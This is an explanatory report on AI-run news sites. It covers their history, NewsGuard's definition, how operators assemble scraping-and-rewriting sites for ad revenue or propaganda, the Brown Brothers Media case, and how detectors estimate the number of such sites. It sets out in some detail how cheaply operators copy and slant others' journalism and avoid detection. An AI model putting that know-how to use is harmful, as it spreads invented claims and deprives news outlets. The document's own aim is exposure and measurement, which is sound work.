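# AI-run news sites and their effects on public information

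## What AI-run news sites are and where they came from

An AI-run news site looks like a news outlet, but its articles are written mostly by a language model (an AI system that produces text in response to instructions), with little or no human checking before publication. The typical operator employs no reporters and uses software to reword stories from outlets that do, usually to earn money from adverts.

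For example, a reporter on a regional paper sits through a council meeting, phones two councillors and writes 600 words on the closure of a swimming pool, which the paper publishes on its website. Soon afterwards, somebody else's program copies the text and instructs a language model to reword it. The program then posts the result on another site under a new headline and a different name. That site's owner earns money from the adverts shown beside the copy, and the paper that paid the reporter receives none of it.

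*Rise of the Newsbots* (Sadeghi and Arvanitis, 2023), the first survey of AI-run news sites, described BestBudgetUSA.com, whose unnamed owner seemed mainly to be summarising or rewriting CNN articles. Dozens of its pages still contained the model's apology that it could not produce 1,500 words but could offer a summary, followed by the summary and a link to the CNN original. Evidently, someone had asked for 1,500 words and nobody had read the reply before it went online.

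Machine rewriting means using a language model to restate an article like this. The model writes piece by piece, choosing a likely continuation each time, and this process doesn't check the finished sentences against the source. The rewritten pool story may therefore include a quotation that neither councillor gave or a closing date that nobody announced. Researchers use the term "hallucinations" for statements that neither the source nor the facts support.

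"Aggregator" is the older word for a service that gathers other outlets' news. It covers sites that link to headlines, publish excerpts, republish whole articles or rewrite them. The further a site moves from linking towards rewriting, the harder it is to establish an article's provenance, meaning who reported it, who wrote it, who owns the site and what the owner copied. Readers can follow a link to the original report, but they have nothing to follow when a site rewrites the story under an invented name.

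### The four tests

A precise definition came in May 2023 from NewsGuard (2023), a company that rates the reliability of news sites and licenses its ratings to advertisers and technology firms, among others. Its analysts list a site only if it meets all of these tests:

- there is clear evidence that AI produces a substantial portion of the content;
- there is strong evidence that the articles go out without significant human oversight;
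- an average reader could assume that people write the articles, because the site has the layout, the bland name or other features of a news site;
- the site has no clear notice that AI produces its content.

NewsGuard first called these "unreliable AI-generated news" sites and now calls them AI content farms. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, shows that the criteria for identifying them have stayed the same. Four invented cases make it clearer which sites meet those criteria.

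| Case | Substantial AI content | No significant oversight | Looks like human journalism | No clear disclosure | AI-run news site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregator that only links to other outlets | No | Does not matter | Possibly | Does not matter | No |
| Newspaper with labelled automatic weather reports | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Local paper with undisclosed AI articles that editors check | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
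| Fully automatic rewriting site without a label | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A local paper that uses software to write its council meeting reports without telling readers is hard to classify. Some readers would object strongly if they found out, but the paper stays off NewsGuard's list only because editors read the copy before it is published. NewsGuard's analysts expected from the start that many news sites would use AI with effective human oversight, and said they would not count those sites.

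But an outsider cannot see whether an editor is at work. The evidence that NewsGuard suggests for the second test is leftover chatbot language, such as an error message in the middle of an article. This catches careless operators but misses those who filter out error messages automatically and still publish articles that nobody has read.

In March 2026 NewsGuard announced a detection service that uses software from Pangram Labs, a maker of AI-text detectors. The service has three criteria: substantial AI content according to Pangram's detector, no clear disclosure, and a misleading appearance (NewsGuard, 2026). These criteria omit the oversight test, so the local paper with the diligent editors would meet them, though NewsGuard's analysts still review the results to remove false positives. The tracking page, which Sadeghi and colleagues updated five days later, still has all four tests. NewsGuard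 sells the data to advertisers who want to avoid such sites, and a looser definition produces a longer list. The four-test definition is better because it distinguishes a newsroom that uses AI from a site where nobody is in charge of the text.

Under the disclosure test, the owner of a fully automatic site could keep it off the list by adding an honest notice, without changing any of its articles.

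### Content farms, spinning and templates

Cheap articles written to attract search traffic are older than AI writing. In the 2000s, several companies built businesses on the idea that online content makes money only at a huge scale, as Shaver explained in *Your Guide to Next Generation Content Farms* (2010). Critics called them content farms, a name the companies disliked.

The best known was Demand Media, owner of the how-to site eHow. Its software analyzed what people searched for, which keywords advertisers bought and what pages already existed on a subject. It then produced groups of keywords, which a second program turned into headlines. An editor checked each headline and offered it to freelancers as an assignment. Shaver put the company's output at 6,000 articles and videos a day, from about 10,000 contributors. Its chief executive had found that assignments the software chose could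 earn 4.9 times as much as editors' ideas.

Writing cost little even then. Poynter, an American journalism institute, reported that Demand Media paid $15 an article and $20 a video. It put the company's expected revenue for the year at $200 million, of which $17 million, less than a tenth, would go to the people who made the content. But the company still needed thousands of freelancers willing to work at those rates, and editors to review what they sent in.

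Little of this output was news. Examiner.com had more than 42,000 contributors and a site for each of 238 cities, yet its chief executive told Shaver, "We're really not covering news." One likely reason is that a guide to crocheting a coat can draw visitors for years, while a report on a council meeting is stale within days, so spending $15 on the guide brought in more traffic.

Google responded in February 2011 with a change to its search ranking, later known as Panda. According to Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011), the change noticeably affected 11.8% of queries and lowered the rankings of sites that added little of value or copied from others. Google had also just released a browser extension that let people block sites from their results. The ranking change addressed 84% of the several dozen domains that users blocked most.

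People who made a living by copying articles could sometimes get past such duplicate filters with a technique the trade called spinning. A spinning program replaced words with synonyms from a stored list until the text no longer matched the original. It did not account for context, so "Great Britain" could become "Good Britain", and readers would soon notice that something was wrong.

Established newsrooms took up a different form of automation in the 2010s. In 2014 the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, announced that software would produce most of its reports on the quarterly earnings of US companies. As Colford explains in *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*, Zacks Investment Research supplied the figures, and a program from Automated Insights put them into a story structure that AP had helped to design. Each story was 150 to 300 words long. AP's journalists had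 been writing about 300 of these reports a quarter, and the software could produce up to 4,400.

AP staff planned to check every automatic story at first and move to spot checks later. *Automated earnings stories multiply* (White) reports that they found a fair number of errors in testing, and that after the fixes almost the only remaining cause of errors was a wrong number in the data. By then AP was producing more than 3,000 automatic stories a quarter, and its editor said they had fewer errors than the stories people used to write. Each one ended with a note that began "This story was generated automatically" and gave the source of the data (Poynter, 2015). In 2016 AP extended the method to more than 10,000 minor league baseball games a year (Poynter, 2016).

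AP published thousands of automated stories, but their labels alone would have kept them off NewsGuard's list. The stories were made from templates, which produce different errors from machine rewriting. A template contains only sentences its designers wrote, with gaps for figures, so a wrong figure makes a story wrong, but the software cannot invent a quotation. Templates are also no use for copying news, because they need a feed of numbers and cannot turn one outlet's report of a trial into a different report of the same trial.

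### ChatGPT and the first list

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Language models could already reword text, but now anyone who could type an instruction could get fluent rewrites for almost nothing. Content farms had needed freelancers, spinning had produced bad English, and templates had needed data. An operator with a language model and other people's articles had none of these limitations, and could afford to publish stories that would lose their value within days.

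NewsGuard's analysts found the first 49 sites in April 2023, in seven languages, and published the list on 1 May. All 49 had at least one article with leftover chatbot text, because the analysts had searched for such phrases. Their search would have missed sites that removed this text before publishing. One site, CountyLocalNews.com, ran a chatbot's refusal to write about a vaccine conspiracy theory as a headline. Another had an About page made with a free online generator, with the founder's name not filled in. The analysts wrote to the 29 sites that gave contact details. Two confirmed that they had used AI, and 17 never replied.

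Bloomberg reporters reviewed the 49 sites and confirmed that none disclosed using chatbots (*AI Chatbots Have Been Used to Create Dozens of News Content Farms*, 2023). Sadeghi and Arvanitis noted that most of the sites published bland, repetitive text rather than false claims. Within three weeks the list had grown to 125 sites, and by March 2026 it had reached 3,006. A separate count, reported in Jordaan's *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (2026), had passed 15,000 for French sites alone.

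DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation, is an example of how a language model changes the work of someone who already copies the news. For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected nearly everything the site had posted and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September, the operators copied stories word for word, largely from the far-right American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the source's name with their own. From that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories elsewhere. One article published that day carried a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

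Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. This comparison is conservative because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, and the researchers used the busier period before that as the baseline. They could not rule out that something else changed inside the operation at the same time.

Pasting articles already cost almost nothing, so cheaper writing can hardly explain the whole rise. Wack and colleagues point to a wider choice of sources. When the operators pasted articles, they depended on outlets that already shared their slant. With a language model, they could take an ordinary report from Fox News, or a Russian one that needed translation, and have it rewritten with the slant added. Stray notes in the articles also show that the model scored source stories for importance, presumably to help decide which ones to use.

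### Why people run them

Most known sites appear to exist to earn advertising revenue. Automatic systems place the adverts with little regard for the page's quality, so a false story can earn as much as a true one. In October 2025 a site called News 24 published a claim that Coca-Cola had threatened to drop its sponsorship of the Super Bowl over the choice of half-time performer. Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl, but NewsGuard found adverts for Expedia and AT&T, among others, alongside the story.

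Earnings depend on traffic, and some owners get it by buying publications that already have readers. Brown Brothers Media, run by three Australian brothers, acquired dozens of real news publications and filled them with articles under more than 50 author names, many with fabricated credentials, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated 'News' and Fake Journalists*. The brothers said they had 50 million page views a month, Harrison Dupré and Christian reported in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (2026).

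Other owners sell space in the articles themselves. Search engines treat links from other sites as a sign that a page matters, so a business may pay for a link in what looks like a news story, or for a whole flattering article. Some of the first 49 sites published sponsored content, according to Bloomberg. These buyers need a site that looks respectable more than one with many readers, and a steady flow of rewritten news makes a site look respectable.

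Sites built for political influence work in much the same way. Most of DC Weekly's articles were there to make the site look like a working newsroom, so that a few invented stories could pass for news. One of these claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, and members of the US Congress repeated it. NewsGuard has linked 358 of the sites on its 2026 list, about an eighth, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that imitates local newspapers in the United States and Europe. The tactic is not confined to foreign states. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, October 2026) describes sites of unknown origin aimed at key races for the US House of Representatives. People as well as software can write fake local papers for political ends, so a site that poses as a local paper is not necessarily AI-run.

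All of these owners can use the same scraper, language model and website template, and one site can serve more than one purpose. A site called CitizenWatchReport published a false claim that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. Russian state media picked up the claim, and it then spread to large social media accounts in the United States. Propagandists can use such a story whatever the owner's reason for publishing it. That reason often stays unknown because the owner is unknown. In *The rise and fall of an AI-driven 'local news outlet'*, Payne (2026) tried to find out who was behind the South Florida Standard, but the search mainly showed how easily the people behind such sites can stay hidden.

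## How a site is built and kept running

The owners of AI-run news sites are often hard to identify, but the people who build the sites advertise openly. In June 2024, a search for "automated news" on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, brought up 471 sellers, who charged between $10 and $300 a site. *I Paid $365.63 to Replace 404 Media With AI* (2024) describes how 404 Media, a journalist-owned technology news outlet, hired one of them to find out whether software could replace its staff.

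### What $365.63 bought

One of the outlet's founders placed the order with a freelancer in Turkey, whom NewsGuard had already identified as the builder of four AI-generated news sites. The bill came to:

- $250 for the freelancer, whose advertised price of $100 turned out not to include AI;
- $59.88 for the address Prototype.Press and a year's hosting;
- $42 for WordPress Automatic Plugin, an add-on that copies posts from other websites into the WordPress publishing system;
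- about $14 in tax and service fees.

404 Media also supplied a key to OpenAI's API, a paid service that lets a program send text to a language model and get an answer back. The founder asked for "hard news", mentioned liking 404 Media and The Verge, and picked a page layout. Two days later the site was running and had articles on it.

On Monday 17 June the site published 53 articles, while 404 Media's staff of four publishes at most six a day. One article rewrote a story that the founder had published the same day, without crediting or linking to it. The control panel showed that the site was also copying Wired, CNET, The Verge and the innovation section of Forbes. 404 Media's staff found this funny until they noticed an in-depth Wired investigation among the rewrites. The founder then hid the site from the public, but it kept producing articles.

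The freelancer had mostly connected tools that were already on sale. The plugin, which dates from March 2011, had sold almost 40,000 copies. Before ChatGPT, its users could link it to a spinning program, and the language model replaced only that program.

A few months earlier Jack Brewster, who worked at NewsGuard, had hired a freelancer to build a similar site for The Wall Street Journal's *How I Built an AI-Powered, Self-Running Propaganda Machine for $105* (2024). The freelancer charged $80, and the web address and hosting cost $25. The freelancer said he had made more than 500 such sites. If that is true, his total is about a sixth of the number of sites NewsGuard had listed by March 2026.

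Both sites ran on language models that are now more than two years old, so their clumsier sentences are a poor guide to what a site built today would publish. The descriptions of these two sites are still the fullest public accounts of how the parts of such a site work together.

### From the web address to the finished page

An operator first rents a web address, which anyone can do by the year. Brewster chose the name Buckeye State Press to remind readers of the Columbus Dispatch, an old Ohio newspaper. Companies that rent out web addresses don't ask who will edit a site or answer complaints, although somebody has to decide both when a newspaper opens.

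Many news outlets publish an RSS feed, a list of their newest articles in a format that programs can read, and the plugin can take whatever appears there. Other articles start from what people type into search engines, which probably explains why Prototype.Press ran a guide to internet providers in South Dakota on the same day as its news. A news editor would ask whether a story is true, new and needed by the site's readers, but the program depends on the judgment of the editors whose articles it copies. If they made a mistake, the copy repeats it and may still contain it after the original is corrected.

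Next, the program fetches the article and extracts the text. An editor who wanted another outlet's story would ask permission, pay for it or at least give credit. The plugin's developer told 404 Media that users are responsible for what they copy, and that he publishes instructions for blocking the plugin from a particular site. In practice, that leaves outlets to block the plugin themselves, and they may not know it exists. Fiverr responded that such sites have legitimate uses, such as republishing government material.

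Nobody checks what the program collects. Lit Sports News, another site by the same freelancer, copied an NBC Sports Chicago article, including the line thanking an insurance agent for sponsoring it. A crime site he had built sometimes posted in Russian, apparently by accident.

To rewrite each text, the program sends it to the language model with a standing instruction. Brewster, who could edit the instruction for his site, told the model to write at least 300 words from a conservative perspective and to promote Bernie Moreno, a candidate for the US Senate, where it could. The site rewrote a local woman's obituary so that it ended by comparing her values with Moreno's. Two days later Brewster changed the instruction to favour Moreno's opponent, Sherrod Brown, and the site reported that Brown had made a surprise visit to a fig festival, though there is no record of the visit.

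In a newsroom, an editor would compare a rewritten story with its source and call someone to check doubtful details. On an automated site, a single instruction shapes every article, and the owner doesn't have to read any of them. The founder of Prototype.Press found no factual errors in the site's rewrites, but some mentioned "the author" without explaining who that was, and another ended with a paragraph about the responsible use of AI that was not in the original.

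The site then adds a picture to the article. The freelancer advised 404 Media against AI-generated images because they would cost more and might be inaccurate, and suggested taking photographs from the same sites as the copied text. A picture editor would check who owns a photograph and whether its caption is accurate. AI images avoid the ownership question but also need checking. Another of the freelancer's sites illustrated its news with AI images of soldiers with deformed limbs.

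A byline normally names the person responsible for the article. The crime site instead named the outlet it had copied, so Fox 11 Los Angeles appeared as an author. Other operators invent people. *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline* (Waugh, 2026) describes a company that reused the byline of a journalist it had fired.

Finally, the program files the article under a heading such as "science" and publishes it. At this stage, a newspaper would read the article one last time and, if the story were risky, consult a lawyer. The freelancer said that most of his clients use the generated text to help with their own writing, and an owner could read every article before it is published. But at 53 articles a day, one person working eight hours would have nine minutes to read each article and check it against its source.

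Brewster estimated that running the site at 50 to 100 articles a day costs $5 a month for hosting and no more than $3 for the language model. That is about half a cent or less per article, compared with the $15 Demand Media had paid its freelancers.

At that price an owner can run many sites. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), a study of AI-written websites of all kinds, found 18 that shared one Google advertising account, so their ad revenue went to the same person or company. These sites covered recipes, homes and lifestyle rather than news. Each was built around a narrow search term such as "eggs" and had one fictitious author. Together they had more than 290,000 posts.

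### New, revived and converted sites

Buckeye State Press and Prototype.Press used new web addresses. A more recent example is The Wire by Acutus, which went online on 29 December 2025 and published 94 full-length articles in less than four months, according to the newsletter Model Republic. It had no bylines and named no editors. Tom's Hardware reported that an automated system drafted the stories.

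Acutus did more than reword other people's articles. In April 2026, someone calling himself Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, asking for a written interview. The email already contained the headline of the article Chen was supposedly still researching. Calvin passed it to Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies, who concluded that Chen was almost certainly not a real reporter. Johnston then found code on the site showing that AI had generated nearly all the articles, as Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) explains. Acutus also published less than one article a day, far fewer than a site that depends on advertising.

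A new web address has the disadvantage that no other sites link to it yet. An operator can avoid this by taking over an abandoned address. When an owner stops paying the yearly fee, the address becomes available again, and old links still lead to it. For example, CGS.org belonged to a nonprofit, the Center for Governmental Studies, in 1997. It later carried generic blog posts on subjects from the weather to tattoos.

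He and Govindan measured how common such histories are. In 2025 they searched Bing for 10,000 how-to questions, ran an AI-text detector on 15 pages from each site they could assess, and classed 2,470 sites as mostly AI-written. Of these, 1,669 (67.6%) had at least one page in the Internet Archive from before 2023.

| History of the address | Mostly AI-written sites | Share | What the operator starts with |
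|---|---|---|---|
| No archived page before 2023 | 801 | 32.4% | A name |
| Archived earlier, but apparently unused or dormant before ChatGPT | 555 | 22.5% | Old links, sometimes a name that people remember |
| Apparently in use before ChatGPT | 1,114 | 45.1% | Links, an archive and existing readers |

The middle row combines 326 addresses that had almost no archived pages before ChatGPT with 229 that once had pages but none from 2020 to 2022. The Internet Archive doesn't save everything, so its crawler may have missed some of these sites' pages. That is unlikely to explain most of the gaps, because both patterns were much rarer among the older sites that were not mostly AI-written. Of the older AI-written sites, 19.5% had almost no archived pages before ChatGPT, compared with 1.6% of the other older sites. The gap from 2020 to 2022 appeared in 13.7% of the older AI-written sites and 4.2%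 of the others.

Two thirds of the older sites that make up the 67.6% had apparently been in use until shortly before ChatGPT, and many may still have the same owners, who stopped writing the posts themselves. On employeebenefitscenter.net, which the researchers found in a separate sample, the author's name and the subjects never changed, but the later posts were shorter and more formulaic. Archived text cannot show whether a site like this was sold, so the 67.6% is not the share of operators who bought an old address.

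The writing itself clearly changed. He and Govindan examined 883 continuing sites with enough pages from both periods. Their detector flagged 5.4% of the pages from before ChatGPT as AI-written, compared with 65.3% of the later ones. Nearly all of the earlier flags were presumably false alarms. On RAMIndustries.com, every car-maintenance guide from the later period opened with stray formatting code that had almost certainly come from a chatbot.

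These sites also seem to have started publishing faster. Among those with a steady record before ChatGPT, the typical AI-written site had 2.3 times as many newly archived pages afterwards, while the typical site in the comparison group had 0.7 times as many. Archived pages measure publishing only indirectly, since the archive's crawler may visit a site more often when more pages link to it. But the gap is wide enough that faster publishing is still the most likely explanation.

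All of this comes from how-to searches, so it describes AI-written sites in general. Nobody has published the same breakdown for news sites, where the shares could be quite different. Established news titles do convert to AI-assisted production, though. *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) found that one person was writing more than 50 stories a day for the business news site, roughly the pace of Prototype.Press. Quartz has a named human author, so whether it counts as an AI-run news site depends on how much checking one person can do at that speed.

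### Brown Brothers Media

The best-documented buyer of working publications is Brown Brothers Media, the company of the three Australian brothers. It started in Singapore in 2020 with a few brands, several of which the brothers had founded, such as Ideapod and Hack Spirit. They moved to Vietnam, where living and labour were cheap, and used gig writers there and in the Philippines, according to AV Club's *Read This*, which summarises Futurism's investigation.

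In 2024 Brown Brothers Media dismissed a large share of its writers as it adopted generative AI, former insiders told Harrison Dupré and Christian. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* that the company bought more sites as it automated more. This makes commercial sense, because readers are harder to get than articles once articles cost almost nothing to produce.

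Brown Brothers Media took over DMNews in February 2025. It also bought VegOut, a magazine about plant-based food; Space Daily, which had been running for more than 30 years; and Silicon Canals, which had covered European startups since 2014. When it announced the Silicon Canals deal, the company said it expected the editorial focus to continue under the existing editor-in-chief. VegOut's founder, who had run the magazine for about ten years, later complained that the buyers had made it "just another AI-written content website".

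Buying an existing news site leaves reporters with more sources than starting one at a new address, such as press releases, a seller who may regret the sale and dismissed writers who are willing to talk. Johnston had none of these for Acutus and had to work from an email and the site's code.

Harrison Dupré and Christian counted many thousands of AI-generated articles a month across the network, but Brown Brothers Media promises in *Our Publications* that experts write every article, that somebody reviews each one for accuracy and that AI only assists. The company lists 13 titles and more than 25 editors and writers. Even at 3,000 articles a month, 25 people would each have to produce 120, or about six every working day. It is hard to see how anyone could write and review that many without leaving most of the work to the software.

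The company's figure of 50 million monthly page views comes from a 2025 press release about DMNews. Outsiders cannot easily verify it without the sites' internal data, but it is at least plausible, since Futurism estimated ten million a month for Space Daily alone.

After the reporters began asking questions, the company deleted large numbers of articles and many of its author profiles, including one for an invented former NASA engineer. In a statement to Tangermann (2026) for *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer*, the company admitted that before May 2026 its publications had used bylines that did not identify real people, some with false credentials. It called this wrong and said that in May it had stopped using those bylines, begun removing or correcting the old articles and published editorial standards.

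The company describes the deletions as part of a clean-up it had already started, while the reporters link them to their own enquiries. Both could be true, since the investigation took months. But the new standards had limited effect. According to Tangermann, Space Daily was still publishing nonsense in late September.

Futurism published its investigation on 17 September 2026. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) reported in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* that the company had stopped publishing across the network by 30 September, at least for the time being. Most of its traffic seemed to come from Google. Google had given the reporters only a generic comment before publication and had taken no lasting action that they could see.

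After the article appeared, the sites vanished from Google News, and by 5 October even a search for their exact names no longer found them, according to the Greek outlet Madata.GR's *Σκάνδαλο στην αμερικανική δημοσιογραφία με εταιρεία που αγόραζε site* (2026). The company may have stopped because of the bad publicity or because readers could no longer find its articles.

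## How researchers find and count the sites

Few AI-run news sites leave as many leads as Brown Brothers Media did, so researchers usually have to work from the published pages.

### Searching for chatbot messages

NewsGuard built its first list by searching for chatbot phrases left in published articles. According to the Bangkok Post, its analysts looked for phrases such as "my cutoff date in September 2021" on CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking social media posts, and Meltwater, a media monitoring service. They then ran the articles through GPTZero, an early AI-text detector, which estimates whether a language model wrote a text. The analysts also used several common search engines, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*.

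This method produces few false alarms. Reporters quote such phrases when writing about chatbots, but an analyst can quickly recognise those articles.

Searching for leftover chatbot messages misses many AI-rewritten articles. GlobalVillageSpace.com, a site based in Pakistan, published 17 articles containing such messages in six months. One of them, a reworked New York Times story about an American football player, ended with a message about trying to make the article "Google-friendly". NewsGuard's *Misinformation Monitor* (2023) estimated that the site probably had dozens more rewritten articles, if not hundreds, which the analysts could not identify because they contained no such message.

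The list still grew quickly, from the first 49 sites to 150 by 8 June 2023 (NewsGuard, 2023). *Watch Out* (O'Connor, 2024) reports that it had reached 1,121 by 11 November 2024. A list like this grows when operators open new sites, but also when analysts search harder, and the totals alone do not show how much each contributed.

### Two kinds of detector

To find the careful operators, researchers need software that can detect AI-written text from the writing itself. They describe its errors using sensitivity, the share of AI-written texts it flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of human-written texts it wrongly flags.

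Pangram, the detector that NewsGuard uses, is a classifier trained to tell human writing from language model output, using examples whose source its developers know. Pangram Labs sells its best version and gives away a smaller one, Open Pangram, which scores a text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). A classifier can fail on text unlike its training examples, so the developers have to keep adding samples from new models.

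Binoculars is a free statistical detector that needs no AI-written examples. It uses a language model to measure how surprising each word of a text is, given the words before it. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their writing usually contains fewer surprises than a person's. But an article about an obscure fish will be surprising whoever wrote it, so Binoculars divides the surprise by a baseline, which it gets by comparing two language models' predictions for the same passage. A low result suggests that a machine wrote the text. The test can fail on famous human writing that the models have memorised, which is why it gave machine-like scores to a website that hosts the Bible.

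Laboratory scores are a poor guide to how either kind of detector performs on the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set Open Pangram to flag 1% of the human-written texts in a standard test collection. They then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when almost nobody was publishing AI-written text, so nearly every flag had to be an error. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates caused them rather than the writing.

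Pangram's commercial version did far better. The researchers ran it on 20,100 of the old pages and it flagged two.

Formatting also affects Binoculars. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) gave it the same AI-written passages as plain text and inside the code of a web page. Binoculars caught all of them as plain text but only 88.6% inside the code, while the scores from Pangram's commercial detector did not change.

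Visokay and colleagues tested the free detectors Open Pangram and Binoculars on 258 texts that a person and a model wrote together. Open Pangram flagged 94.2% of them, and Binoculars flagged 34.1%. On English texts that a model had written entirely, both detectors scored about 72%. A count of "AI-written" pages therefore depends partly on how often the chosen detector flags jointly written text.

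### False alarms and how to correct for them

Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms when most sites are human-written. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 sites are AI-run and a detector catches all 50. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 950, that adds 9.5 human-written sites on average, so about one in six flagged sites is a false alarm.

The proportion of flags that are false depends on how common AI-run sites are. If 200 of the 1,000 sites were AI-run, the same detector would correctly flag 200 and wrongly flag eight, so fewer than one flag in 25 would be false. A detector that works well on a collection of suspicious sites may therefore be unfit for screening every local paper in a country.

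An error that would ruin an accusation against a single site does less harm to an estimate of the total, because researchers can correct for it. The share of sites that a detector flags has two parts: the AI-run sites it catches and the human sites it flags by mistake. Specificity is 1 minus the false-positive rate, so:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

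Solving for the true share gives:

**true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

If a detector with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 12% of sites, the true share of AI-run sites is (0.12 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.10 / 0.78, which is 12.8%. In a sample of 1,000, about 128 sites are AI-run. The detector correctly flags about 103 of them and wrongly flags about 17 of the other 872, for a total of 120 flagged sites.

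In this example the misses and false alarms nearly cancel out, but they don't always. If the sensitivity is 50%, the same 12% of flags implies that 20.8% of the sites are AI-run. If the sensitivity is 80% but the specificity is only 90%, the estimate drops to 2.9%. The correction is reliable only if the error rates are accurate, so researchers have to measure them on text similar to what they are counting.

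### Judging a whole site

He and Govindan took a different approach in DeGenTWeb and tried to reduce the errors before counting anything. A detector may misjudge one page, but if the same person or program wrote the whole site, its correct results should outnumber its mistakes over many pages. Their program works as follows:

1. It collects pages from a site and extracts the main text, leaving out menus and footers.
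2. It keeps English pages of at least 200 tokens (words or parts of words), discards those made up largely of lists or repeated lines, and drops any page that shares more than half its text with others on the site.
3. If 15 pages remain, it runs Binoculars on each. If fewer remain, it gives no verdict.
4. It reduces the 15 scores to nine deciles, which are the scores below which 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the pages fall.
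5. A second classifier, which works on sites rather than pages, takes those nine numbers and decides whether the site is mostly AI-written.

To train and test this site-level classifier, the researchers used 10,000 sites archived in 2014, long before ChatGPT. They also made AI versions of 1,172 old sites by keeping each page's layout and replacing its main text with text from a language model. They repeated the test 30 times with different random halves of the data. In nine out of ten trials, the classifier wrongly flagged no more than 0.12% of the human sites and missed no more than 1.5% of the AI ones. When they gave it only one page per site, it missed about 15% of the AI sites.

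At a false-positive rate of 0.12%, the program would wrongly flag only about one of the 950 human sites in the earlier example. This rate is more convincing than the one for an earlier version of the program because it comes from a large test set. He, Govindan and Madhyastha (2025), in *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?*, tested that version on 120 sites, and it classified them all correctly. It then flagged 16 of 1,315 real sites whose pages all dated from before ChatGPT, an error rate of 1.2%.

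He and Govindan ran the newer program on 117,069 sites from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It classed 7.3% of them as mostly AI-written. The share rose from 2.0% among sites that first appeared in the archive in the second half of 2022 to 25.0% among those that first appeared in the first half of 2025. It was 20.9% for January to July 2026, although that figure comes from only 2,839 sites.

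The apparent fall is probably a fault in the measurement. The website company Wix overhauled its AI site builder in September 2026, and DeGenTWeb missed all 67 sites that the researchers made with the new version. The researchers also generated seven sites with each of nine models released in 2026. DeGenTWeb missed every site written by GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 or Kimi K3, and most of those by Claude Sonnet 5.5. It still caught most or all of the sites written by MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Seven sites per model is a small test, but DeGenTWeb missed so many that a larger test would hardly change the conclusion.

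Binoculars was supposed to avoid this problem because it does not rely on training examples. But its own, older models evidently predict the newest models' text only about as well as they predict human writing. In a further test, Pangram's commercial detector correctly classified all 1,320 pages, half from the new Wix sites and half from 2014. That test cost about $100. Checking 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000 with Pangram, compared with about $300 with Binoculars, so the researchers kept Binoculars and present their figures as lower bounds.

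The true share could be well above 20.9%. With the error rates from the original tests, the correction formula raises the figure only to 21.1%. But if the newest models have cut the program's sensitivity to 60%, for example, the true share would be about 35%. Nobody knows the real sensitivity, because it depends on which models site owners use.

DeGenTWeb may also miss many AI-run news sites that have a language model rewrite other people's articles, especially if they ask for only light rewording. This weakness matters more for news than for the rest of the web. He and Govindan did not want to flag people who polish their own writing with a model, so they tested the program on 328 human-written sites whose text they had models rewrite. It flagged at most three, which they count as a success. But a news site that rewrites somebody else's article gives the model the same kind of task, and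 no detector can tell from the text alone whether the person who requested the rewrite also wrote the original.

### Lists of AI-run news sites

For news, the best evidence comes from lists that people have checked. NewsGuard's list had 3,006 sites when the company announced its Pangram-based service in March 2026, more than double the number a year earlier. The company said the list was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month.

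By July 2026 the count had reached 3,749, the latest available, according to Jordaan. That is an increase of 743 in about four months, or fewer than 200 a month. The July figure may already have been some weeks old, or growth may have slowed. The new software may also have found a backlog of older sites early in the year, which would have made the monthly rate look higher than the rate at which new sites were opening.

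Jean-Marc Manach, an investigative journalist who writes for the French news site Next, has a much longer list. Early in 2024, Google Alerts started sending him to news sites he had never heard of, whose journalists turned out not to exist. He had found about 75 sites by May 2024, 1,000 by February 2025 and, according to Press Gazette's *French journalist who uncovered 4000 fake AI news websites*, 4,000 by July 2025. A year later he had found more than 15,000 in French, about 1,500 in English, over 200 in German and 130 in Spanish.

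Manach, a journalist, has found about four times as many sites in French as NewsGuard has in 16 languages. Much of the difference probably comes from owners who launch many sites each. Fewer than 300 people or companies launched over three quarters of the sites on Manach's list. About 100 of them run link farms, which are groups of sites that exist largely to raise other pages' search rankings by linking to them. Some of these groups have more than 100 sites, and Manach mentions networks of more than 10,000. If a single network of that size is on his list, it makes up about two thirds of the French total, and many of its sites may have almost no readers.

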